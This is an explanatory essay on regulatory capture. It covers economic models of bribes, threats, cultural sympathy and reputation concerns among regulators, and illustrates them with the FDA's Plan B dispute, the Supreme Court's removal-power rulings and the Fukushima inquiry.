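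Lim and colleagues then tried to rule out other explanations. If regulators were trading leniency for favors, the effect should have been larger in more corrupt states, but it wasn't. If former regulators were teaching banks how to exploit the rules, a connection to one regulator should also have helped banks supervised by another, because the same rules apply to all banks. But connections to the Federal Reserve helped only the banks it supervised. Also, 86% of the connections came from advisory posts with no role in supervision. Lim and colleagues conclude that connections bias regulators psychologically.

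This conclusion is less secure than the finding that connected banks held less capital. Corruption in a state's government is weak evidence about federal bank examiners. A director who has advised the Federal Reserve may also know its people and priorities. That knowledge would help a bank only with that regulator, and it need not involve any bias.

### When the industry may be right

An official who agrees with an industry may simply be right. Even the 2008 crisis doesn't prove that the earlier policies were unreasonable, since a sensible decision can turn out badly. In the blog post *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak (2013) recalled that the hard part of writing about cultural capture was distinguishing it from ideology. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) conceded that regulatory decisions always have several sufficient causes and that data on social ties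 are hard to find.

Lim and colleagues' comparison of regulators suggests one way to distinguish influence from agreement. A good argument should persuade every competent official, whether or not she knows the person making it. If only officials with ties to a bank accept its argument, the ties probably matter. Researchers could also give officials the same analysis but attribute it to a bank for some and to a consumer group for others. Finally, they could track how officials respond to new evidence. Those who agreed with the industry on the merits should change their minds about as quickly as outside experts do.

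None of these tests would show that the industry intended to influence anyone, and Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires that intent. Some ties arise without any effort by the industry. Kwak quotes an employee of the federal agency that oversaw offshore drilling, who said that almost all of its inspectors in one Louisiana office had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and that they had grown up in the same towns. Kwak accepts that cultural influence is not always capture in the strict sense.

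### A change in what the supervisor wants

The agency in Laffont and Tirole's model cares only about its income. We can represent cultural capture by supposing that an official also cares about the firm, and values each dollar the firm gains as much as α dollars of her own. By proving that the firm is efficient, she costs it a rent of Φ(e), which feels to her like losing α·Φ(e). Congress must make up for this loss even if the firm offers her nothing. She reports honestly if

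s₁ − s₀ ≥ Φ(e) × the larger of α and 1/(1 + λf)

As before, the term 1/(1 + λf) is the part of the reward needed to outbid the firm's best favor. Congress doesn't have to add it to the part that offsets the regulator's concern for the firm's gain, because a firm that spent its whole rent on favors would have no gain left for her to care about.

In the original example, the rent is $317,000 and the reward is $254,000, which is also enough for an official with an α of up to 0.8. Sympathy matters when Congress stops the favors. A selfish official would then report honestly for a flat salary, but one with an α of 0.5 would still need about $159,000, and no ethics law could reduce this amount. If α were 1, the reward would equal the whole rent, and Congress would save nothing by learning the truth.

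Higher pay can work here because the official has proof and knows what it means. It works much less well if culture has changed her judgment. Suppose 20% of the financial products in a new class are dangerous, and a warning sign is four times as likely to appear in a dangerous product as in a safe one. An official who knows this and sees the sign puts the chance of danger at 50%. A colleague who shares the industry's confidence thinks only 2% are dangerous, so when she sees the same sign she puts the chance at about 7.5%.

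Reporting the product costs either official $10,000 in extra work and friction, and Congress pays a bonus only if the danger turns out to be real. A $20,000 bonus is enough to make the well-informed official report it, but her confident colleague needs $132,500. If Congress offered everyone the larger bonus, well-informed officials would report any product with more than a 7.5% chance of being dangerous, and the agency would raise many false alarms. No bonus would persuade an official who was certain the products were safe. Kwak argues similarly, without the mathematics, that a regulator who sells decisions will switch sides for a better offer but one who identifies with the industry won't.

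### Sympathy for campaigners and professions

An official could equally sympathize with a group that opposes the industry. In Laffont and Tirole's pollution example, local residents gain if the agency hides proof that a firm is inefficient. An official who shares the residents' outlook might hide that proof without any favor in return. Kwak notes that critics sometimes accuse the Environmental Protection Agency of being captured by environmental groups. But people who join the agency to protect the environment share the purpose of the laws they enforce, so to show capture, critics would need evidence that the groups had led the agency to depart from that purpose.

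Capture can also work through a profession. Moss and Carpenter describe how special interests might influence an agency indirectly, by capturing the academics it relies on for expertise and appointments. Officials could then consult only experts who seem independent and still hear the industry's view. A close circle of researchers who move between AI companies, campaigning groups and government testing institutes could have the same effect.

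A shared outlook can also develop without anyone capturing the agency. *The Liberal Tilt of Financial Regulators* (Chen, Kalmenovitz and Sosyura, 2026) reports that Democrats outnumbered Republicans four to one among 4,500 SEC staff. The imbalance persisted under presidents of both parties and was greater in senior ranks. The paper attributes it to the kind of people who choose public service.

### Choosing staff and protecting dissent

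If pay can't correct a shared bias, an agency has to hire more carefully. It can't easily exclude everyone from the industry, because it needs their knowledge. About half of Dutch financial supervisors came from the financial sector. Veltrop and de Haan propose instead to strengthen supervisors' professional identity through training and professional associations. Their results fit this proposal, but they didn't test whether such programs work.

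An agency can also recruit from several backgrounds. *The Non-Revolving Door* (2021) identified only five lawyers in the SEC's enforcement division in 2019 who had previously represented shareholders suing companies. None of the division's senior or middle managers had done so. The SEC's lawyers may therefore have absorbed corporate defense lawyers' view that such suits do little good, though their backgrounds alone don't prove it.

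Diversity helps only if the agency lets people disagree. Suppose that half of all candidates have an industry blind spot that would make them miss a particular danger. A single examiner misses it half the time. If an agency chooses three examiners independently and any one of them can report the danger, they all miss it only one time in eight. If it hires all three from the same firm, they may share the blind spot and do no better than one. If all three must agree before reporting the danger, they report it only one time in eight, so the search for consensus that Beim described would make even a diverse team worse than a single examiner.

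Letting any examiner report a finding will also produce more mistaken findings, so someone has to review them. Kwak suggests appointing devil's advocates inside agencies and having outsiders check the analysis. Segarra proposed a simpler arrangement to Silva. She would submit her own conclusion and accept it if her superiors overruled her. The agency would have a record of both judgments, and anyone who later examined Goldman's policies could see which was right.

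## Can threats and political pressure do the work of rewards?

Threats may still work on a regulator who wants nothing from an industry. In an interview with ProMarket, the economist Rafael Di Tella said he knew several good people in government who took no money but still couldn't deliver good regulation. They worried about smear campaigns, lengthy lawsuits and the harm to their families.

### Honest officials who give way

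In *Capture by Threat*, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2003) model a policymaker who wants to be reelected. The hope of reelection is enough to produce good policy in all circumstances when nobody can harass the policymaker, but only in some circumstances when "nasty" interest groups can. An honest and able leader may therefore adopt bad policies or delay reforms.

Suppose an official gains something from each right decision, in career prospects and peace of mind, and gains more when the public has more at stake. The gain is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100,000. If a company can do her $30,000 worth of harm, she gives way in the 30% of cases that matter least to the public. If the harm were $60,000, she would give way in 60% of cases, including some that matter a good deal.

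Dal Bó and Di Tella conclude that the public should make harassment more expensive and office more rewarding. If good decisions helped the official keep a job worth $20,000 more to her, she would give in to harassment in only 10% of cases. The public may also prefer "strong" leaders, because attacks hurt them less, and may sensibly ignore bad press about a politician's private life.

In Laffont and Tirole's model, threats also increase the reward Congress must pay the agency for an honest report. In the original example, Congress had to pay $254,000 to outbid the firm's best favor. If the firm could also threaten $50,000 of harm after an honest report, the reward would have to be $304,000. If the threat exceeded $63,000, the reward would have to exceed the $317,000 of rent that the report saves. A law against favors wouldn't reduce the part of the reward that offsets the threat.

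### Silver or lead

Colombian drug cartels used to ask judges and other officials "plata o plomo?" (silver or lead?), meaning a bribe or a bullet. In *Plata o Plomo?*, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006) analyze groups that use both bribes and threats, where the threats include lawsuits and smear campaigns as well as violence.

The official earns a salary w. A corrupt deal costs her c, which covers her conscience and the risk of detection. The group offers a bribe b and threatens harm p if she refuses. She accepts if

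w + b − c ≥ w − p

or b ≥ c − p. Each dollar of threatened harm therefore saves the group a dollar of bribe. The drawback for the group is that some officials can't or won't accept, and it then has to pay for carrying out the threat.

In the table's invented example, c is $60,000, the salary is $150,000, and half of all officials would refuse any deal. A bribe of b thousand dollars costs the group b²/30 thousand dollars, so the cost rises faster than the bribe. Harm of a given size costs the group as much as an equal bribe in the second row, and a third as much in the third row.

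| Situation | Bribe | Threatened harm | Smallest favor worth pursuing | What the job is worth to the official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes only | $60,000 | $0 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| Threats cost as much as bribes | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Threats cost a third as much | $15,000 | $45,000 | $30,000 | $105,000 |

Threats reduce the bribe a group has to pay, so groups with less to gain can afford to bribe and corruption becomes more common. A small bribe is therefore not evidence that an industry has little influence.

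The values in the last column determine who enters public office. In the second row, an official who refuses suffers $30,000 of harm, and one who accepts gets a $30,000 bribe for a deal that costs her $60,000. Either choice leaves her $30,000 worse off and makes the job worth $120,000, so people who could earn more elsewhere don't apply. When the group can only offer bribes, officials can decline without being harmed, so the job is worth at least its salary.

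Limiting an official's discretion also helps by keeping the job attractive. If she controls no favor worth more than $50,000, the group in the second row leaves her alone and the job is again worth $150,000. But Dal Bó and colleagues acknowledge that able people may also want discretion to use their skills. Their model measures ability by what a person could earn in the private sector, so we can learn little from it about people who join an agency for its mission.

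Their evidence is anecdotal, though some of it is striking. In June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded the resignation of 463 mayors. Within two months it had killed two mayors, and 222 of the 463 had resigned. An example closer to ordinary regulation comes from Argentina, where banks could easily sue the officials who supervised them. In 2002 the central bank's president, Mario Blejer, asked for legal immunity, partly because he was struggling to recruit directors. He resigned when Congress refused.

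Immunity protects honest officials from false charges and corrupt officials from true ones. Dal Bó and colleagues find that immunity reduces capture where courts are ineffective and increases it where courts work well.

### Why an official would believe the threat

*Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) explains why a group might carry out a threat against an official who refuses it, even though doing so costs money and can't undo the refusal. In the model, the group deals with a series of officials, each of whom sees how it treated the earlier ones. The officials think it is probably an ordinary group that dislikes wasting money, but that it might be a "tough" one that always punishes refusal.

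The numerical example has ten officials. Yielding costs each official 3, being punished costs her 1.3, and punishing costs the group 1. We can read these figures as $30,000, $13,000 and $10,000, and suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that the group is tough.

Threats lower the bribes to the first six officials from $30,000 to $17,000 each, because these officials expect certain punishment if they refuse. Suppose the sixth refuses. If the group does nothing, the last four will know that it was bluffing and demand the full $30,000. Punishing the sixth costs the group $10,000, but keeping its reputation saves it about $15,800 on the last four bribes, so it punishes. If the seventh refuses, keeping its reputation would save only about $6,900 on the remaining three bribes, so punishment is no longer certain. The last four officials therefore receive larger bribes, of about $21,100,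 $26,100, $28,300 and $28,700. The group pays $206,000 in total instead of $300,000 and never has to punish anyone.

If yielding would cost an official $30,000 and punishment would cost her $40,000, a group with a strong enough reputation could make her do the favor and also pay the group $10,000. In this model, a lobby differs from a mafia in how much harm it can do and how much doing that harm costs it.

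Like the public hiring in De Chiara and Schwarz's model, this depends on officials seeing what happened to others. Lawsuits and press campaigns suit this purpose because they are public. But the model of threats takes the initial 10% suspicion as given and has other equilibria, so it shows that threats can be credible, not that they usually are.

### An agency with several masters

A group may not need to attack an official itself if it can persuade her superiors to do so. They can reverse her decisions, cut her budget or fire her. Unlike the benevolent Congress in Laffont and Tirole's model, they also have interests of their own.

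Pablo Spiller's *Politicians, Interest Groups, and Regulators* (1990) treats the agency as serving both Congress and the industry, which compete to influence its decisions. The subtitle includes "Let Them Be Bribed" because a self-interested Congress may gain from letting the industry reward regulators. For example, if later jobs and favors add $50,000 to the value of a regulator's post, people will take it for $50,000 less in salary. Congress will then tolerate the favors if it values honest decisions at less than $50,000. In that case, Congress would no longer want the rules that keep an agency honest in Laffont and Tirole's model, and they would disappear.

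A **political override** occurs when elected officials or their appointees replace or suppress a technical agency's judgment. It is capture only if an interest group's influence causes it and it moves policy away from the public purpose. A minister who reverses an agency because voters want a different balance between cost and safety is exercising democratic control, even if she chooses badly. Her claim to be doing so is weaker if the law makes the decision depend on a fact, such as whether people can use a medicine safely, and she decides according to what voters want. It is weakest if she makes the agency change its findings, since voters then can't tell that anyone overruled it.

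### The health secretary and the morning-after pill

In 2011, American women aged 17 and over could buy the emergency contraceptive Plan B One-Step without a prescription, but only at a pharmacy and with proof of age. Its manufacturer, Teva, applied to sell it without restrictions. Reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including pediatricians, concluded that adolescents could use it safely without a doctor, and the commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, agreed.

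On December 7, Kathleen Sebelius, the secretary of health and human services, ordered Hamburg to refuse. She wrote that the studies didn't cover all ages at which girls can become pregnant, and that the youngest girls understand and behave differently from older adolescents. President Obama publicly supported her. Five days later, the FDA also rejected a petition for unrestricted sale of the older, two-pill version, which campaigners had been fighting over in court since 2005.

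In *Tummino v. Hamburg* in April 2013, the federal judge Edward Korman found Secretary Sebelius's action "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent." The FDA had told Teva that it didn't need to enroll a minimum number of girls aged 11 to 13, so Sebelius had rejected the application for lacking data that the agency had waived. She never explained why 13-to-16-year-olds, whose understanding she didn't question, should also need a prescription. The FDA normally dealt with such worries through labels, and it let shops sell an adults-only diet drug to customers of any age, with a warning.

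Korman ordered unrestricted sale, as the Center for Reproductive Rights reported in *Federal Judge Orders FDA to Broaden Access to Emergency Contraception*. The government appealed but gave up in June and agreed to approve Plan B One-Step without an age limit.

Industry capture can't explain this override, because the manufacturer wanted the opposite result. Opposition to wider access, from religious groups and others, is a more plausible explanation. Korman called the motive "obviously political." He cited Sebelius's failure to file an affidavit about it and a newspaper report that many health experts thought she wanted to avoid angering such groups before an election. Three scientists wrote that the pill was "more dangerous to politicians than to adolescent girls." This is fair evidence of a political motive, but it doesn't show that any group had pressured her. A politician who expects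 an attack may give way before anyone threatens one, in which case an investigator would find no threat.

One could also argue that the secretary's order was democratic control. According to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, Hamburg said that the science supported approval but that Congress had given the secretary the authority to decide. Korman replied that Congress had entrusted such decisions primarily to the FDA and that the secretary had formally delegated her power to its commissioner. The legal test was also only whether consumers could use the drug safely and effectively, not whether young people should be having sex. Korman has the better legal argument, though the election-year motive alone would not have made the order unlawful.

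This override was at least open. Hamburg published her disagreement the same day, so voters knew what the agency had found and who had rejected it. Korman had found in a 2009 ruling that the Bush White House, acting through the commissioner's office, influenced an earlier FDA refusal to allow unrestricted sale. That pressure was more dangerous because the refusal looked like the agency's own scientific judgment.

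### Can a president fire the head of an independent agency?

The president can dismiss the FDA's commissioner at will, along with the heads of most bodies inside government departments, including the US institute that tests AI models. Congress gave members of many independent commissions more protection. For example, a president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The Supreme Court upheld this rule in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

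President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025 without claiming any of these causes. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the protection was unconstitutional, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, and that the Constitution gives this power to the president.

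The ruling directly concerns only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Court left open what happens to lower-ranking officers and to the judges of some specialized courts.

The Federal Reserve is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court ruled for a governor whom Trump had fired. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection from removal because of the Fed's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls it a narrow ruling that the administration had not given the governor a chance to argue her case.

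### Insulation or accountability?

Supporters of presidential control argue that it makes agencies accountable, because voters can punish a president but not a commissioner. The majority in *Slaughter* added that protecting an agency from the president doesn't free it from politics, and often makes it more obedient to Congress instead. Independence hasn't reliably prevented industry influence either, as shown by the Interstate Commerce Commission, which came to favor the railroads.

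Justice Sotomayor answered in dissent that presidents already had considerable influence, since they chose the FTC's chair and shaped its budget, and its priorities changed from one administration to the next. Protection from removal made it harder for them to use an agency to punish enemies or reward allies. She also cited the nineteenth-century justice Joseph Story, who feared that unlimited removal would deter honorable people from public service. Dal Bó and colleagues' model predicts the same effect from any threat that is easy to make. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, also warned that a business out of favor with the White House might get through one agency's investigation and then face new rules and charges from others.

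The theory of immunity suggests that protecting officials from dismissal does good when superiors would mostly fire them for honest decisions, and harm when superiors would mostly fire captured officials. A for-cause rule is meant to separate these cases by still allowing dismissal for misconduct. It does so imperfectly, because a commissioner can be lenient to an industry for years without doing anything a court would call malfeasance.

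Accountability to voters also works better for decisions the public notices. The emergency contraception dispute was famous, and voters could hold Obama responsible for it. Few people will choose a president based on the details of a bank capital rule, but the banks affected have strong reason to lobby the White House about it. The case for insulation is therefore strongest for technical decisions that the public hardly notices, provided the agency publishes its reasons and courts can review them. Court review can be slow, though. The campaigners who sued the FDA in January 2005 waited more than eight years for Judge Korman's order.

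Congress can no longer provide this insulation by protecting commissioners' jobs. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could instead require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts. These rules would make it harder for a president to use a commission against someone, but they would also help an industry that wants no enforcement, because a president who sided with the industry could stop the commission's work by firing enough of its members.

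## When does concern for reputation explain regulators better than capture?

Officials may also favor an industry because they want to appear competent. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, shows how this can happen without a bribe, a job offer or a smear campaign. The firm only has to reveal some of the regulator's real mistakes and keep quiet about others.

### Complaining about one kind of mistake

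In Leaver's model, a utility's costs are equally likely to be low or high, and only the utility knows which. The regulator can be tough and cut the utility's prices, or be generous and leave them alone. Being tough is right only when costs are low. The regulator sees some evidence about the costs, and an able regulator reads it correctly more often. The regulator wants to make the right decision, but she also wants her peers and future employers to think she is able.

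The utility always prefers generosity, so it lets everyone know that it will publicize the facts after a tough decision and keep quiet after a generous one. The regulator's mistakes then become public only if she has been tough.

Suppose half of all regulators are able and read the costs correctly 90% of the time, while the rest do so 60% of the time. If they all follow the evidence, peers who see a tough decision turn out right will put the chance that the regulator is able at 60%. If it turns out wrong, they will put the chance at 20%. After a generous decision they learn nothing and stay at 50%. A less able regulator who sees signs of low costs can therefore expect toughness to leave her reputation, on average, at

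0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%

She looks better if she is generous. The same calculation gives an able regulator 56%, so she gains from being tough.

A less able regulator still has some reason to follow the evidence. Suppose a right decision is worth $10,000 to her in professional pride, and being tough when the evidence favors it raises her chance of being right from 40% to 60%. Toughness is then worth $2,000 to her, but it also lowers her reputation by six percentage points. She will start to ignore the evidence if a reputation of 100% is worth at least $33,000 more to her than a reputation of zero.

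A less able regulator can't always be generous, though. If such regulators were never tough, peers would treat toughness as proof of ability, and she would gain by being tough. In this example she ignores signs of low costs at most 13% of the time, however much she cares about her reputation. The limit rises to 43% if able regulators are right 99% of the time and less able ones only 51%. The bias is therefore modest unless regulators differ greatly in ability.

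The regulator has received nothing and promised nothing, but this looks like favoritism to an outsider because her avoidable errors all benefit the utility. The bias disappears if all of her mistakes become public, since she then can't hide any of them, or if none do. If a consumer group publicized only her generous mistakes and the utility said nothing, she would lean toward toughness instead.

### Terms of office and electricity bills

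Leaver tested this model against a model of capture on the state commissions that regulate American utilities. The test uses rate reviews, the formal hearings that reset a utility's prices. A utility will ask for a review if its costs have risen, but when costs fall, a review happens only if the commission starts one.

Leaver's capture model assumes, as in Martimort's work, that long terms give commissioners and firms time to build trust, which makes favors easier to deliver. It therefore predicts that longer terms lead to fewer reviews when costs fall. The reputation model predicts more reviews, because a longer term delays the commissioner's next job. At an interest rate of 5%, lengthening a term from four years to six reduces the weight she puts on her reputation by about a third.

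The data cover 99 electric utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. On average, a review was 6.3 percentage points more likely under a six-year term than under a five-year one. The difference was 12.4 points for the utilities whose costs had fallen most, and there was no difference for those whose costs had risen most.

Each extra year was also associated with residential prices 0.0666 cents lower per kilowatt-hour. Leaver puts the saving at about $20 per household per year, but this assumes an average household used 105 million BTU of electricity, or nearly 31,000 kilowatt-hours. That is roughly three times what a typical American household uses, so the saving was probably closer to $7.

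States that changed their terms provide a simpler comparison. In five such states, the average term fell from 6.6 years to 4.8, and the share of utilities facing a review fell from 64% to 5%. In 24 states that kept terms of six years or more, the share fell from 57% to 25%. The larger drop in the first group supports the reputation model, but the difference between the groups is significant only at the 10% level.

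The records often don't show who asked for a review, so the data include some requests by utilities to raise prices. The lower prices under longer terms suggest that these requests don't explain the result. Experience is a more serious alternative explanation, since commissioners with longer terms have more time to learn the job. Leaver replies that reviews became less common as soon as states shortened terms, before commissioners could have lost any experience. This argument holds only if the shorter terms applied to people already in office.

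The finding that commissioners with shorter terms are more lenient counts against only one kind of capture, the kind that develops through long familiarity with the industry. It fits explanations based on life after office, which include the revolving door as well as reputation. A commissioner who hopes to work for the industry has most reason to please it when she will need a job soon, so the revolving door also predicts more leniency under short terms. Hilton, who coined the phrase "minimal squawk" in 1972, was describing commissioners who hoped for industry jobs. Leaver sets this explanation aside because laws had largely closed off such jobs, but officials can often get around these laws.

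Leaver suggests longer terms and more appointments of older career civil servants, who worry less about their next employer. Another remedy is to publicize the mistakes that favor firms. Since the early 1970s, 33 states have created publicly funded consumer advocates who could do this. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013) explain that these advocates can intervene in rate reviews and appeal decisions in court but don't make policy.

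### Why a neutral drug regulator might favor established firms

Stigler advised researchers to infer the purpose of a regulation from who gains from it. Carpenter (2004) argues in *Protection without Capture* that this advice fails even in a case that seems to suit it. Large, established drug companies get faster approvals from the FDA, but an agency that treats every company neutrally could produce the same pattern.

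In Carpenter's model, the agency watches trial results come in and decides when to approve the drug. Patients and companies want quick approval. But if the drug proves dangerous, withdrawing it won't restore the agency's reputation, so the agency has reason to wait for more evidence. How much the agency gains by waiting depends on how uncertain it is about the drug.

Suppose approving a drug earns the agency 10 points of public goodwill. If the drug comes from an unknown company, the agency will lose either 0 or 16 points from the harm it does, with equal probability. Approving it now gains 2 points on average. Another year of trials would reveal the harm, and the agency could then approve the drug only if it is safe. If a point next year is worth 0.9 points today, waiting is worth 0.9 × ½ × 10 = 4.5 points, so the agency waits.

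The agency has reviewed many products from a second company and can predict the harm from its new drug more precisely, as either 7 or 9 points. The average is the same, but the agency would approve the drug at either level of harm. Waiting is worth only 1.8, so the agency approves the drug now. It would do the same if this company had a worse record and the harm were 8.5 or 9.5. A company with a below-average safety record can therefore get faster approval than an unknown one.

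In the full model, evidence arrives continuously, and the agency approves the drug when its estimate of the danger falls to

η(t) = rA − K·S(t)²/(2σ²)

Here A is the payoff from approval, r is the rate at which the agency discounts the future, S(t) is its remaining uncertainty, σ is the noise in the trial results, and K reflects the value of keeping its options open. The agency starts with a lower S(t) for a familiar company, so that company's drug faces an easier threshold.

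Companies that enter a market early have another advantage. Carpenter assumes that patients stop pressing the agency once a drug has helped them. If 100,000 people have a disease and each drug cures 40% of those who take it, the first drug cures 40,000 people, the second 24,000 and the third 14,400. The second drug would have to cure two thirds of its patients to be as urgent as the first. Large companies benefit most because they often reach new markets first.

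Carpenter proposes two ways to distinguish this from capture. If familiarity explains the advantage of large companies, the advantage should shrink when researchers account for how many applications each company has made before. This test is weaker than it looks, because a company that has dealt with the agency many times has also had many chances to build the kind of relationship that Martimort describes. The second test is better. The advantage of early drugs should depend on how well patients are organized if the agency is responding to them, and on how well producers are organized if the agency is captured.

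### The FDA and its audiences

*Reputation and Power*, Carpenter's 2010 history of the FDA, applies this argument to the agency's growth. The FDA can keep any new drug off the American market, and Carpenter attributes much of its power to a reputation that "inspires praise and fear." Congress, patients, scientists and drug companies are all audiences for that reputation, and they want different things.

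In a review of the book for Asterisk, a former FDA employee retells two of its main episodes. In 1937 a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, and the FDA worked hard to recover the remaining stock. Congress then let the agency require proof of safety before a drug went on sale. In 1962 a bill to strengthen the agency was failing when a Senate subcommittee leaked to the *Washington Post* that Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve thalidomide, which was causing severe birth defects in other countries. Within three months of the article, Congress passed a law requiring proof that drugs work.

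Capture explains this history poorly. In *Science and Politics at the FDA*, a 2010 interview in Pharmaceutical Executive, Carpenter points out that the drug industry and the American Medical Association strongly opposed many of the FDA's new powers. The agency wasn't simply seeking power either, since it gave patients with HIV and cancer faster access to new drugs in the 1980s, when they accused it of letting them die while it waited for evidence.

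Concern for reputation can be made to fit almost any decision. It can explain a strict decision as an effort to please the audience that fears dangerous drugs, or a lenient one as an effort to please the audience that wants new treatments. Posner's complaint that the economic theory was "spongy" applies here too. A fair test would specify in advance which audience matters most and which mistakes it would notice. *Drug Kingpin*, a critical review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, praises the book's historical scholarship but finds it less useful for understanding what motivates regulators.

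### When blame leads to caution, and when to silence

Concern for reputation made Leaver's commissioners lenient but often made the FDA strict, because people notice a lenient drug regulator's mistakes more easily than a lenient utility regulator's. A family knows when a medicine has injured a child, but a household can't tell that its electricity bill is slightly too high.

Suppose a new drug would save 100 lives and cause 10 deaths. The public would blame the agency for nine of the deaths the drug causes, but for only 5% of the deaths that occur without it. A cautious official would refuse the drug, because refusal brings blame for five deaths and approval brings blame for nine, even though approval would save a net 90 lives. Patients can change this decision by organizing, roughly as AIDS activists did. If they raise the 5% to 20%, refusal brings blame for 20 deaths and the official approves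 the drug.

Caution protects an official before she decides, but silence may protect her better afterward. In *The Blame Game*, Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, describes accountability that can no longer be traced and organizations whose procedures seem to ensure that nobody is responsible for anything. *Blame games, problem denial, and relational distance* (Elston, Cooper and Bilous, 2025) adds that officials who want to avoid blame prefer to deny that a problem exists, because a successful denial ends the argument before anyone asks who caused it.

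An agency that discovers a danger in a product it has already approved might lose 10 points of reputation if it admits the danger, and 40 if it says nothing and outsiders find out. It therefore expects to lose less by staying silent as long as the chance of outsiders finding out is below 25%. An agency that finds the same danger before approval has no such reason to hide it, because finding it shows that the agency is doing its job.

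The FDA's handling of Avandia, a diabetes drug suspected of causing heart problems, fits this reasoning. Commissioner Hamburg published conflicting memos by agency staff. Carpenter told *Pharmaceutical Executive* that Hamburg understood the greater risk of pretending to agree at a time when anyone could talk to a reporter or post online.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the two explanations, and researchers could use it for younger agencies too, such as the institutes that test AI models.

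| Observation | Capture predicts | Reputation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Long for rivals of influential firms, short for those firms themselves | Long for unfamiliar firms and where people would notice harm; shorter where users organize |
| Leniency to incumbents | Greatest for firms with the most to offer officials | Greatest for firms the agency knows well, or where only harsh mistakes become public |
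| Secrecy | The agency hides findings that would cost the firm money, even if they would make the agency look good | The agency hides findings that reveal its own mistakes, even if publishing them would help the firm |
| Response to publicity | Little change unless publicity makes favors riskier | A quick move away from whichever mistake is in the news |
| Longer terms of office | More leniency if deals depend on trust, less if officials hope for industry jobs | Less leniency, because the next employer's opinion matters later |

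Secrecy is probably the most useful of these observations for distinguishing concern for reputation from capture. An agency that finds a serious danger in a product it never approved could improve its reputation by announcing the danger. If the agency stays silent, concern for reputation is a poor explanation, unless the agency fears that the firm could prove it wrong. Delay is much less useful, since both explanations predict that new companies will wait longer.

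Publicity can also make an agency's motives hard to identify, because it both embarrasses officials and attracts politicians. An agency that becomes stricter after an accident may be protecting its reputation or obeying new political leaders. Moss and Carpenter describe research by Gordon and Hafer on mine safety, which found that public attention and changes of political leadership together affected enforcement, beyond the industry's influence.

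### When reputation makes capture easier or harder

An official can care about both favors and reputation. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency needed a reward of $254,000 to report proof that the firm was efficient. If the discovery would also improve the official's reputation, and she values that improvement at $50,000, a reward of $204,000 is enough. But if it would show that she had missed the same thing last year, she needs a larger reward to offset the embarrassment, just as she would if the firm threatened her. Concern for reputation therefore protects against capture when the evidence exposes the firm, but helps the firm when the evidence also exposes the agency. Having someone new review an old decision avoids some of this problem.

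Political influence can also increase what a firm gains from the advantages in Carpenter's model, because the payoff from approval depends on patients' demand multiplied by the firm's influence. Influence is therefore worth most to the company that reaches a market first. Companies can sometimes affect patients' demand too. Asterisk's reviewer notes that patient groups became more professional and prominent with the help of industry money. In 2016 the head of the FDA's drug center overruled her staff and approved Exondys, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, despite limited evidence that it worked. If a company funds the patients who campaign for its drug, an agency may respond to people in real need and still do what the company wants.

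Drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992. The fees fund more reviewers and faster decisions, which patients also want, but they make the agency look dependent on the industry. Carpenter would keep the fees, call them a tax and end the contractual link between the payments and the agency's performance.

The two motives also make it harder to choose how long officials should serve. A regulator with a short term worries about complaints that might hurt her next job search, while a very long term gives her and the firm time to learn to trust each other. Leniency might therefore be lowest with terms of intermediate length, and Leaver warns against concluding that regulators should have jobs for life. Most of the states in the study had terms of four or six years, so the data provide little evidence about much longer terms.

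## What did the Fukushima and Deepwater Horizon inquiries find?

Researchers who study an agency from outside usually see only what it publishes, while a disaster inquiry can also read internal records and question the officials who wrote them. The inquiries into the explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010 and the meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in March 2011 bear directly on capture. The Japanese parliament's inquiry explicitly found capture, while the American inquiries put more weight on conflicting duties, scarce resources and lack of expertise.

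### A nuclear regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power

The earthquake of March 11, 2011 cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the electricity grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators. Engineers call the loss of both supplies a station blackout. Cooling failed, and three reactors melted down.

Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed ten people, including two scientists, two doctors, two lawyers and a local resident, to investigate the Fukushima accident. They held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. Their July 2012 report, the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, calls the accident "manmade" and blames "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO," the Tokyo Electric Power Company, which ran the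 plant.

The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. A separate advisory body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, wrote safety guidelines. The power companies dealt with both through their trade association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies.

The Fukushima inquiry found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. NISA didn't publish its assessments or its instructions to the company, and it kept no records of them, so outsiders couldn't learn of the danger. NISA also accepted the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' method for estimating tsunami heights without checking it, although the power companies had been improperly involved in developing it.

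In the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission considered whether to require plants to withstand a long station blackout. It asked the power companies to write the explanation of why this wasn't necessary.

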